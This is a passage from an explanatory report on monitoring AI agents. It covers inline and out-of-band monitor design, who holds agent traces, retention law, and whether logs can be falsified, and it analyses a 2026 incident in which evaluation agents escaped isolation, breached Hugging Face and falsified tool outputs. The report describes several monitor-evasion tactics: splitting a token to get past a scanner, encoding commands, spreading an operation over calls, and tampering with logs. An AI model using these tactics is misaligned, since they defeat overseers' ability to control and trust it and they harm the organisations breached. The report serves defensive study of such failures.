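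Either line is hard to apply from the text of a call. Deleting a database is reversible only if the backup works, which the monitor may be unable to check. The install command in the dependency update also looks reversible because the engineer can uninstall the release, but that would not undo the upload of the keys. Sorting calls by type would have put tool call 4 in the group that can wait.

### What a late alert can still change

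An out-of-band monitor, or the person who receives its alert, still has several responses available after an action has happened:

| Response | What it can prevent | When it comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| End the run | The run's later actions | The run is over, or has left behind a process or account that works without it |
| Revoke credentials | Further use of those credentials | Someone has already taken the data or created new credentials |
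| Restore a backup | Lasting loss or damage inside a system | The organisation has deleted the last backup from before the damage |
| Notify those affected | Harm that they can still avert themselves | They have already suffered the harm |

If no one discovered the theft in the dependency update until a nightly audit, the engineer would have to assume that the thief had already used the keys, and would need to search the logs of every system those keys opened. Notifying the owners of those systems would still be useful, because they can search their own logs.

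These responses also differ in how much disruption they cause after a false alarm. A five-minute pause delays the run by five minutes, while revoking a production key can take a service offline. It makes sense to let a monitor pause a run automatically on fairly weak evidence and to require a person to approve the other responses. Restoring a backup can also destroy the records an investigator needs, so someone should copy the damaged system first.

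### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to test whether its models could find and exploit security flaws. Agents in the tests got out of their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, with some from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had been using an internal service for software packages as an improvised message board. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board in the week of the intrusion, and that some tried to tamper with logs.

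OpenAI's report gives most of the dates below, with times in UTC:

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still don't see the significance of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run and the message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
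| 4–5 July | The package service fails late on 4 July, and an alert follows on 5 July | Responders discover that agents had administrator control, take the service offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 6–7 July | | OpenAI puts a rebuilt service online on 6 July and resumes its cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not know |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
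| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool raises an alert about unusual activity involving identities and permissions | Responders begin stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Credentials found in the investigation match ones stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and blocks ExploitGym entirely |

Agents gained administrator control of the package service on the evening of 26 June. The alert came reasonably fast, on 27 June, but the response failed. Responders connected the activity to the right evaluation and knew about the message board, but they let the run continue. They didn't discover the administrator access until the service broke down, nine days after the agents had obtained it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts both this alert and the observations in May among the warnings OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

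The response of 5 July was quick but too narrow. OpenAI repaired the service and blocked the routes the agents had used. It resumed the evaluations two days later, although the people in charge of the response didn't understand how the agents had been coordinating. Within a day, agents had reached the internet through the rebuilt service. The intrusion of 11–13 July came from those evaluations, so keeping them off until someone had explained the message board would probably have prevented it.

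OpenAI failed to detect the intrusion and didn't know about it until a week afterwards, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Even the alert of 19 July concerned later activity inside OpenAI's own network. The company connected that activity to the breach only because responders had preserved files from an outside account that the agents used, and Hugging Face recognised credentials in those files.

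OpenAI had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding, not on research workloads such as evaluations. In March it reported that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, but that figure was for its coding agents. Even if the figure was accurate, an agent in a different programme could run unmonitored.

On 19 July, the response was slow again. Five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and created a new administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later. If the August rule had applied and the teams had treated the alert as the most serious kind, they would have had to pause the runs by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets at 14:43.

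On the same day, agents in a separate evaluation found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. In the early hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, which would have remained if responders had only stopped the runs.

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and improving its monitors' ability to find that kind of behaviour. An earlier page would not have been enough by itself, because the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach and did not prevent it. The new default may matter more. On 27 June, staff needed a reason to stop the run. Under the August rule, they would have needed conclusive evidence that the alert was false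 to let the run continue, and they had just confirmed that the activity was real.

Hugging Face had the same two problems on a shorter timescale. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected the intrusion by using a language model to sort its security telemetry and then correlating the signals. The agents spread through its systems over a weekend. Their last action came at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that serious signals page someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

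During the investigation, Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own servers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Anyone who plans to use a model in the human review stage should test it on records that contain attack commands before an incident.

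### For and against inline checks

Only an inline check can stop a harmful action that nobody can undo. After the incident, OpenAI tested Auto-review, the inline reviewer in its coding agent Codex, on some of the runs involved. In these preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. The agents had worked without it because the evaluation was meant to measure their full capabilities.

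An inline check can also redirect the agent without ending the run. When Auto-review refuses an action, it gives Codex a reason. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex then found an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. OpenAI stops the run after repeated refusals, partly because the agent might otherwise keep trying until an action gets past the reviewer.

The drawbacks of blocking may be modest. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* says the blocking monitor catches 93% of high-severity failures, with false alarms on less than 1% of harmless tool calls, and adds 3–5% to the cost of running the agent. These are the vendor's own figures. Even a low false-alarm rate adds up over a long run. A six-hour run with an action every five seconds has 4,320 actions, so a 1% rate would mean about 43 unnecessary refusals or questions. A developer who has to answer that many pointless prompts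 will probably start approving them without reading them.

Inline checks have gaps in coverage too. Watcher can check every tool call in Claude Code before it runs, but in Codex it can check only the calls for which Codex asks permission.

A more serious objection is that each refusal gives the agent information about the monitor. In one case OpenAI describes, a scanner blocked an agent's command because it contained an authentication token. The agent split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole token. The agent stated in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

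Crosley reports broader evidence from EvasionBench, a test by Schmotz, Prinzhorn and colleagues (2026) with 50 tasks that an agent can complete only by doing something the monitor prohibits. The agents know about the monitor. Given three attempts, the agents most prone to evasion tried to get around it in up to 98% of cases and succeeded in up to 88%. They encoded commands, spread an operation over several calls, or retried until the relevant history was no longer in the monitor's view. Because real tasks seldom conflict so directly with the rules, these rates are weak evidence of how often evasion happens in ordinary work. The results do show that a monitor that sees only recent history is a poor defence against a persistent agent.

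An out-of-band monitor that only records its verdicts gives the agent no such feedback, and it can read the whole series of attempts. It can still misgrade them, though, and by the time it finds the successful attempt, the action has already happened.

### Mixed designs

A monitor can work outside the request path and still stop a run. After incidents like the one with the token, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads the sequence of actions as the agent takes them. The monitor looks for signs that the agent is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alert was false. The pause doesn't have to wait for the run to end or for a person to be awake.

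OpenAI tested this by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the agent had permission to kill on its machine, but it timed out before it ran. The low-severity rating seems to reflect the result more than the action, and a monitor has to judge an action before the result is known. OpenAI gives no catch rate and notes that the model did not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the replays.

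The system that OpenAI described in August starts even earlier. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators. Only someone who runs the model can do this, so most customers of closed models can't. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

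Simple rules about the order of actions can be fast enough to run inline. Crosley's examples include refusing a deployment until the tests have passed, and pausing an agent that has read an untrusted web page before it sends data out. Crosley also cites Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), who wrote such rules in a formal logic of time. Their method detected violations better than language models that judged the sequence directly, and the models did worse as the relevant events got further apart. Such rules would miss a harmful sequence that nobody had thought of, but a slower monitor that reads the whole run can help catch it.

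An organisation could also let the agent run ahead of the slow monitor until it reached an action that nobody could undo, such as publishing a package or sending an email. The agent would edit files and run tests without waiting, but the harness would hold an irreversible call until the monitor had read everything up to that step. If grading took a minute and a six-hour run contained ten such calls, the agent would wait ten minutes in total. Waiting a minute before each of the run's 4,320 actions would add three days.

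This arrangement could catch harm that builds up over small steps before the final, irreversible step. The harness would still have to recognise that final step, and it would have let the install command in the dependency update through without waiting. To cover that case, the organisation would have to hold every command that runs unfamiliar outside code, or block the machine from connecting to addresses it doesn't need.

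## Who holds the records and who may read them

A monitor needs the text of everything the agent read and did if it is to hold an irreversible call until it has read the whole run. An organisation wouldn't want most of its own staff to read much of that text, let alone another company. It therefore has to settle who stores the records, who controls access to them and who decides when to delete them.

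### What a full trace exposes

With every kind of content capture on, the trace of the dependency update would contain the engineer's instruction, the project's list of libraries, both shell commands and the test output, none of which is very sensitive. But coding agents also open proprietary source code, customer records that someone copied into a test database, and configuration files with passwords in them, and a full trace includes whatever the tools returned. If the project's tests printed their environment variables, the trace might contain the same access keys that the install script stole.

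The records can also hold many copies of the same secret, because the harness resends the conversation with each model call. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's optional export of raw request bodies includes the full history in each one. In a run with 300 model calls, a password that a tool printed just before call 11 would appear in 290 request bodies, unless the harness shortened the conversation. Deleting the original tool result would not remove those copies.

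Telemetry records and the software around them are attractive targets for intruders. In the Hugging Face incident, the secrets agents read inside OpenAI included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

Traces also contain data about the people who use the agent. Claude Code's telemetry includes the email address of anyone signed in with a Claude account. It splits active time into the user's time at the keyboard and the agent's working time, and it counts commits and lines of code. Without reading any prompts, a manager could chart when each engineer starts work and how often they refuse the agent's requests. These figures are easy to put on a dashboard but are poor measures of an engineer's work, since someone who spent the morning at a whiteboard would look idle.

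An export without content can still reveal more than an administrator expects. Anthropic notes that Cowork's events always include the paths of the folders a user connects to a task. A folder name such as "Redundancies March" can itself be sensitive. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* adds that the export also includes API error messages, whatever the setting, and that these sometimes repeat part of the request that caused the error.

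### Four custody arrangements

| Who has custody | Who can search the records | Who can delete them | Who can disclose them, or face an order to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation running the agent | Staff with access to the store | The organisation | The organisation |
| The model provider | The provider, under its own rules; the customer, where the provider offers a tool for it | The provider, on a schedule; the customer, for some products | The provider, and the customer for anything it can retrieve |
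| An outside monitoring company | The customer's staff, and the company's staff as far as the contract allows | Both, under the contract | Both |
| Split: content with the customer, scores or metadata with someone else | The customer can search the content, and the other party only the scores | Each party, for its own part | Each party, for its own part |

The organisation has the most control when it runs everything itself. Elastic's security team runs both the collector and the database on its own servers, as Niemi describes, and the collector accepts data only from clients with a secret token. The team can search across users and keep the records as long as the law allows. It can also delete them, which is a weakness if they show that the organisation did something wrong. A court order normally suspends the team's freedom to delete records.

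The organisation rarely has the only copy of what an agent run recorded. Claude Code sends its OpenTelemetry data only to the destination the customer chose, never to Anthropic, but Anthropic has already received the text of the model calls to answer them. An organisation with strict access rules for its own store still needs to find out what the provider keeps.

Providers keep some records for their own purposes, such as detecting misuse, and customers generally can't search these. Providers keep other records for the customer, and these can be extensive. Anthropic's Compliance API lets organisations retrieve transcripts of employees' sessions, including Claude Code and Cowork sessions that ran on the employees' own machines, which engineers may not expect. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a default retention period of six years for those local transcripts.

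A court can also order a provider to keep customers' records for a lawsuit in which those customers are not parties. In 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted.

Using an outside monitoring company creates another copy of the records and another group of staff who might read them. The customer can limit this by hosting the monitoring software itself. Apollo Research offers a self-hosted version of Watcher. Its scheduler, which triggers the regular reviews, reads no session content and has no credentials for a model provider, but the monitor that grades the sessions needs the content. If the monitor uses a hosted model, the text still goes to that model's provider.

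If the organisation allows it, developers can also use a `.watcher-ignore` file to keep sessions from being uploaded to Watcher's server. Fixed rules still apply to those sessions, but no model grades them. The file protects confidential projects but leaves a gap in coverage, and anyone who wanted to avoid review could also use it.

### Split custody and the provider's dilemma

Providers have their own reason to keep content. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company requires 30 days of retention for its most capable models, even from customers who had zero-retention contracts, because some attacks show up only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. A classifier that looks at one request at a time might block most of them without recognising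 that they are part of one attack.

OpenAI agrees that examining single interactions is not enough, but proposes that the customer control the records. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the content on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity.

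Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented the two companies' policies as opposites, but the difference has since narrowed. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards now lets eligible organisations use the same models while the data retained for safety goes to their own storage.

Split custody works well for an honest customer. A security company that triggers an alert by testing its own systems can check the alert against its records and show OpenAI the relevant part. A customer who is planning an attack has no reason to share anything, so OpenAI would have to decide whether to cut off the account based on a category and a severity. Under Anthropic's standard 30-day arrangement, an approved reviewer can read the flagged content before deciding. Split custody protects customers better against a curious or careless provider, but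 it makes the provider more dependent on the accuracy of its automated reviewer.

Under this arrangement, OpenAI could give a court the alert's category, or encrypted text that OpenAI can't read, but anyone who wanted the conversation would have to ask the customer.

### What metadata alone can show

With content capture off, as it is by default in Claude Code and current versions of Cowork, a monitor gets only metadata. For the dependency update, the difference looks like this:

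| Question about the run | Metadata only | All content capture on |
|---|---|---|
| Who started it, and when? | The account and the time | The same |
| What was the task? | Only the length of the instruction | To update a named library |
| What did the agent do? | Read a file, fetched a web page, edited a file, ran two shell commands | The same, with the file, the address, the edit and the commands |
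| Which release did it install? | Unknown | The version in the edit from tool call 3 |
| Did the tests pass? | The second shell command succeeded | The test output |
| Did anything upload the keys? | Unknown | Unknown |

The last row is the same in both columns because the harness never recorded the upload. The content would still help with this attack. Suppose 12 of the company's 400 runs that day installed the new release, and a week later researchers announce that it steals keys. With the content, an analyst could find the 12 runs in one search and have the affected engineers replace their keys. With only metadata, any run that included a shell command could be one of the 12.

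A monitor without access to content could still apply some fixed rules. It could count failed calls, or flag a run in which the agent fetched a web page and then ran a shell command, though the second rule would flag nearly every dependency update. Rules that depend on what the agent wrote would no longer work. When OpenAI's coding agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried to get around it, the attempt was recognisable from the full transcript. Claude Code's default events would record a similar case only as a failed shell command with a general error category, followed by more shell commands, which is also what ordinary debugging looks like.

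A monitor restricted to metadata also can't check whether an agent's account of its work is true, because it would have only the length of the final message and nothing to compare the account with.

One compromise is to collect metadata centrally, leave the full transcript on the engineer's laptop, and ask for it only when something looks wrong. This keeps most content out of the central store, but it works only if the metadata is enough to identify the runs that need investigating. The engineer, or perhaps the agent, could also wipe the laptop before an investigator asks for the transcript.

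### Removing content at the source or at the collector

If the harness removes content before sending anything, the content can't leak from the network, the collector or the store, but no one can recover it from them after an incident either. This approach also depends on every machine having the right settings. For Cowork, Anthropic recommends explicitly setting the list of captured content to empty, because some older versions send prompts and tool inputs when an administrator leaves the setting blank.

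If the collector removes the content instead, the organisation can write one rule for everyone. It can also, for example, send full events to a small security team and stripped ones to the people who track costs. But the sensitive text has already left the laptop by then, and the rule has to cover every field where that text can appear.

Such a rule can fail when a software update adds a field. Claude Code's event for a user's prompt originally had the text only in a field called `prompt`. Since version 2.1.287, the event also has it in `prompt_text`, because some databases lose the first field. A collector rule that deletes only `prompt` would have worked before the update and let every prompt through afterwards, without an error. With tracing on, the text also appears in a span attribute called `user_prompt`. A rule that keeps only approved fields would be safer, since it would drop a new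 field until somebody had looked at it, but the monitor may miss useful new fields in the meantime.

Deleting whole fields is crude, so organisations often search the text for secrets and remove only those. A program can easily recognise keys that follow a known format, but a password in an ordinary sentence is harder to find because it has no set format. The agent that split its authentication token into two disguised fragments would also have got past such a tool. The program can also remove too much. It may mistake a Git commit hash for a key, since both are long strings of random-looking characters, and the analyst then loses the most reliable link between a run and the code host's log.

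If the program replaces every secret with "[REDACTED]", a monitor can't tell whether the key an agent read in one step is the one it sent out in another. Giving each secret its own code, used every time that secret appears, preserves the connection. An ordinary hash, a fixed-length code computed from the text, is risky because anyone can hash guesses and look for a match. A six-digit customer number would take at most a million guesses. Anthropic gives the same reason for withholding the hash of an organisation's Claude Code settings unless the administrator asks for it. A hash that also depends on a secret key prevents such guessing, provided the key is stored separately from the hashes.

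### Access within an organisation

Some people who deal with alerts don't need to read the runs. Watcher separates permission to request a review from permission to read a session's content. A user allowed to have any session graded can order a deep review without access to the transcript, so an engineering manager, for example, could ask for a check on a worrying session without reading a colleague's prompts. A written review can still repeat sensitive details from the transcript, so a bare score is safer to share widely. Someone still has to be able to read the content, because a score of 8 doesn't show whether the alert is false.

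OpenAI applies a similar idea to its internal coding agents: people see only the conversations that the monitor flags. At the rate IT Brief UK reported, moderate alerts would have led colleagues to read at most about one conversation in 10,000. Some employees will still object to surveillance by a program that reads everything, but it is very different from letting a security team browse their conversations.

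Letting people read only flagged runs makes it harder to find out what the monitor misses, because they would need to sample the unflagged runs that the privacy rule protects. Testing the monitor on planted misbehaviour avoids this conflict, as would using sessions from volunteers. An organisation could also let people read a small random sample of unflagged runs, tell employees about it in advance and remove their names.

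Anthropic says that, by default, no employee can read the conversations it retains from its most capable models. A small set of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. An employer could apply the same rule to its own security team, since a person who can search everyone's traces can also look up a colleague out of curiosity.

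### How long the organisation must keep records, and when it must delete them

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and some safety components. Article 12 requires that these systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. The provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 19), and so must the deployer, the organisation that uses the system (Article 26). Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can set a different period.

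These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

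An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, though one that updates software dependencies is unlikely to. The monitor could also qualify, because the Act's list includes AI systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A security team that used a model only to look for stolen keys would have a good argument that it wasn't evaluating workers, but that argument would weaken if managers began using the model's scores in performance reviews.

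The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, is already in force and instead limits record-keeping. Under its principle of data minimisation, an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. Under storage limitation, it may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. Neither principle sets a fixed retention period. Replacing names with codes reduces the privacy risk, but the records remain personal data for an organisation that can reverse the codes.

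An organisation can comply with both laws if it keeps different types of records for different lengths of time. Article 12 requires records of events, but generally not the full text of every prompt. The organisation could keep metadata for six months, full transcripts for one month, and the transcripts of flagged runs until it has closed the case.

A month can be too short, however. An OpenAI team first noticed agents using the improvised message board around 26 May 2026, and OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, 55 days later. If the only copy of the May transcripts had been in a store with a 30-day limit, it would have been deleted by 25 June. Keeping flagged transcripts longer helps only if a person or system flags them before they are deleted.

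Deletion can also fail without anyone noticing. Claude Code periodically deletes old session data from a user's machine, but the deletion runs only when somebody starts the program. If nobody starts it for a year, the transcripts stay on the machine for that year.

### Zero data retention

Under a zero-data-retention contract, the model provider agrees not to store the customer's prompts and responses after answering a request. Ordinary terms let the provider keep them longer. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says that the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days.

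Several of the exceptions to zero retention affect agents in particular:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted agents | Not eligible; Anthropic keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them, unless the customer hosts the agents itself | The agents endpoint is not eligible and keeps its data until the customer deletes it |
| The most capable models | 30 days of retention, unless Anthropic authorises otherwise or the customer uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI can withdraw eligibility for particular models and customers, with written notice |
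| Large batches of requests | Not eligible; 29 days | Not eligible |
| What the provider may keep anyway | Flagged content, data under a legal hold and the results of safety classifiers | Images that may show child sexual abuse, for manual review |

The API may not block features that a zero-retention arrangement doesn't cover, and Anthropic advises customers on its older zero-retention contracts not to rely on it to do so. A developer could therefore move some of the organisation's data onto the standard retention terms by adding Anthropic's MCP connector to an agent, which takes a few lines of code.

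OpenAI can withdraw a customer's eligibility for zero data retention in two ways. Under the first, it keeps the content in encrypted logs that no person may review unless the law requires it. Under the second, which it may use only to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. Zero data retention therefore applies to a given model at a given time, and a customer with strict obligations should know in advance what it would do if OpenAI notified it of a withdrawal.

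Zero retention also removes a backup. If the provider keeps records, an organisation might recover some of a run from them when the harness's records are lost on the way to the monitor. A zero-retention contract doesn't cover the organisation's own copy, so an organisation that stores full transcripts indefinitely gains little privacy by having its provider store nothing.

### Disclosing traces after an incident

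After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the agents' traces and provide $100 million in computing power for cyber defence. He has since called for a law requiring companies to disclose such attacks and publish their agents' traces, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face’s CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks*. The traces would show both what the agents did and what the engineers had asked them to do.

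eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* argues that OpenAI's report gives the company's understanding of events, while traces would show more directly how the models interpreted their task and changed tactics. This difference is the basis of the case for publishing the traces. Other companies could use them to test whether their own monitors would have raised an alert. A duty to publish would also apply when the company would rather withhold the traces, which is when a voluntary report is least likely to be complete.

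OpenAI preferred to control the release. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it would conduct a review with external advisers and then publish a technical report, which it did in August. TechSpot noted that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to release the traces and that doing so would likely expose detailed information about its systems. This objection is about security as well as commercial interests, since the traces contain working attack methods and would also contain the victims' secrets. The agents obtained Hugging Face's production credentials and downloaded four of its private code repositories, so releasing a complete trace could harm Hugging Face again. Delangue seems to accept this, because he asked for redacted traces, according to another report by Fortune (2026).

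METR has proposed giving independent researchers complete transcripts after serious incidents. The researchers could also run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Public traces would not provide this additional access, which METR thinks investigators need to find out why an agent misbehaved. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, which is slow for a victim who needs to know what the agents took. METR suggests a narrower first inquiry so that basic facts can be published sooner.

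Existing law does not clearly require any of this. LawAI, writing before all the facts were public, concluded that OpenAI might have had no legal duty even to disclose the incident. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but not to the public. The Next Web points out that this duty applies once a model is on the market, while the model mainly responsible for the intrusion was an internal research model. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so it may be less clear that OpenAI was exempt.

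US states have used their existing powers instead. Fifteen told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. These demands cover only records that still exist, and they don't guarantee that the public or the victim will be able to read those records.

A staged release seems the most defensible option. The victim would quickly get the records that concern its own systems, independent investigators would get everything under confidentiality, and the public would get a redacted version later. OpenAI would have an interest in what was redacted, so the investigators should compare the public version with the complete one before it is released.

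## Whether the records can be falsified or altered

Comparing a redacted transcript with the complete one helps only if the complete one is accurate. A record can be false when the software writes it, or someone can alter or delete it later. Cryptographic logging can reveal alterations and deletions, but it can't show that a record was false from the start.

### Who could cause each failure

Suppose the harness's log of the dependency update shows that the project's tests passed. The entry could be false from the start, because the harness records whatever output it receives, and a program could have printed "all tests passed" without running any. If the tests failed and the log recorded the failure, an agent with access to the log could later edit or delete the entry. The operator (the organisation that runs the agent) could do the same, for example to hide its negligence from a customer.

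| Observation point | Who could make a false record? | Who could change a true record later? | Who could remove a record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The operator; an agent that can interfere with its tools or with the harness | The operator; an agent that can write to the log | The operator; an agent that can delete the log |
| Provider's servers | The provider; an operator or agent that can falsify the tool results the harness sends | The provider | The provider; the operator, where the product lets customers delete records |
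| Gateway | The operator; the agent, in any value that it supplies itself | The operator | The operator |
| Operating system | The machine's administrator; an agent with administrator rights | The same | The same |
| Systems acted upon | The system's owner; an agent or operator using someone else's credentials | The system's owner; an agent with administrator rights there | The same |

The table leaves out the outside monitoring company because the company's ability to falsify or alter records doesn't depend on where they come from. It can change or remove anything in its own store, and it can make false records wherever it supplies the recording software. An operator that keeps its own copy of the records can check for both.

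An agent can also gain permissions during a run. The agents in the Hugging Face incident started with permission to install packages and ended up as administrators of the package service, so by the fourth day they might have been able to alter a log that they couldn't alter on the first. Someone other than the agent or the operator may also tamper with the records. The install script in the dependency update ran with the engineer's permissions, so it could have edited any log on the laptop that the engineer could.

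Calling records "tamper-proof" means little without specifying who can't alter them. Akidau and colleagues call the transcripts in the Redpanda design tamper-proof, but the term covers tampering by the agent, not by administrators, who are assumed to be trustworthy.

### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

The best evidence that agents falsify their own records comes from the Hugging Face incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of these agents took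 part in the attack.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. These included whether the agents had tried to conceal their actions, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. METR took no payment but accepted API credits, and the investigators used about $400,000 worth. They couldn't query the research model behind most of the activity or retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves. Instead, they requested datasets from OpenAI, which supplied them and attested that the transcripts were unredacted.

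OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. It limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. According to the investigators, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the report. They also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their editing decisions.

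The investigators discovered the falsified records only on their third visit, so they would have missed them if the investigation had ended after the planned two days. The extra visits also gave them more transcripts to examine. OpenAI had first supplied about 285, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion, but its later check suggested that these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the last visit, it searched for the location of the message board instead and supplied 1,196 transcripts. Together, the two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 transcripts.

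### Errors by the AI readers

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol read them. These AI readers wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it. The investigators caught several errors. One reader missed a large amount of data when it prepared a figure, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

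The readers also tended to adopt the agent's point of view. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose malicious code in a private Hugging Face repository, under a harmless-looking description. The reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second reader review the case, it suggested the first may have overstated the concern, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the action.

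GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, so in some cases it was assessing copies of itself. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any. They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. Without the model, though, people could have read only a small sample of the material in the six days available.

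### What the 7% is a share of

The investigators found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of 1,300 transcripts. In each of these 96, at least one recorded command or output differed from what had really happened. The reported figure of 7% is therefore the share of transcripts with at least one falsified record.

The share of falsified tool calls was probably far smaller, because the falsifications were small tests within very long runs. The share of agents was also smaller, because the investigators mainly read transcripts that mentioned the message board, where agents shared the technique. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the evaluation. If there were 20,000 and none outside the sample falsified anything, the share would be about 0.5%.

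Within the sample, however, 7% is a minimum. The AI readers missed some cases that the investigators knew about from other work, including one by the agent that had started the message board. An earlier search for deception had found none of the falsified tool calls.

All the cases the investigators found were obvious. In one, the agent's command should have printed one word, but the transcript shows another. They looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, although good enough falsification might leave no evidence. They argue that such falsification is far more sophisticated than these crude tests, and that if it had occurred, they would have expected to find some cases in between. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on AI readers that had already missed simpler cases.

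The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. At least 20% of the agents in the sample expressed a clear interest in tampering, or about 50% by looser criteria. They often discussed the tampering openly in their reasoning, which they didn't try to disguise, and their preparations stayed in the transcript. A monitor that read the whole run, including the reasoning, had a good chance of noticing, but one that received only the tool calls and their outputs would have had less evidence.

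The agents had less success altering records that already existed. They edited and deleted log files inside their own containers, but OpenAI logged the transcripts through a separate mechanism, so the transcripts weren't affected. Some agents tried to force a reset of their container, which would have wiped their recent activity from the transcript. The investigators saw no sign that this had worked by 13 July, the end of the period they were allowed to examine. Agents gained control of more of OpenAI's infrastructure after that date, so the investigators couldn't rule out later tampering.

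In its own report, published the same day, OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see", which seems to contradict these findings. OpenAI may mean that no agent altered a log after the system had written it. That would be compatible with what the investigators found, because the system would have accurately logged a false output. But the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators contained the false outputs, so if OpenAI's monitors read the same transcripts, they received the false outputs too.

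### Hash chains

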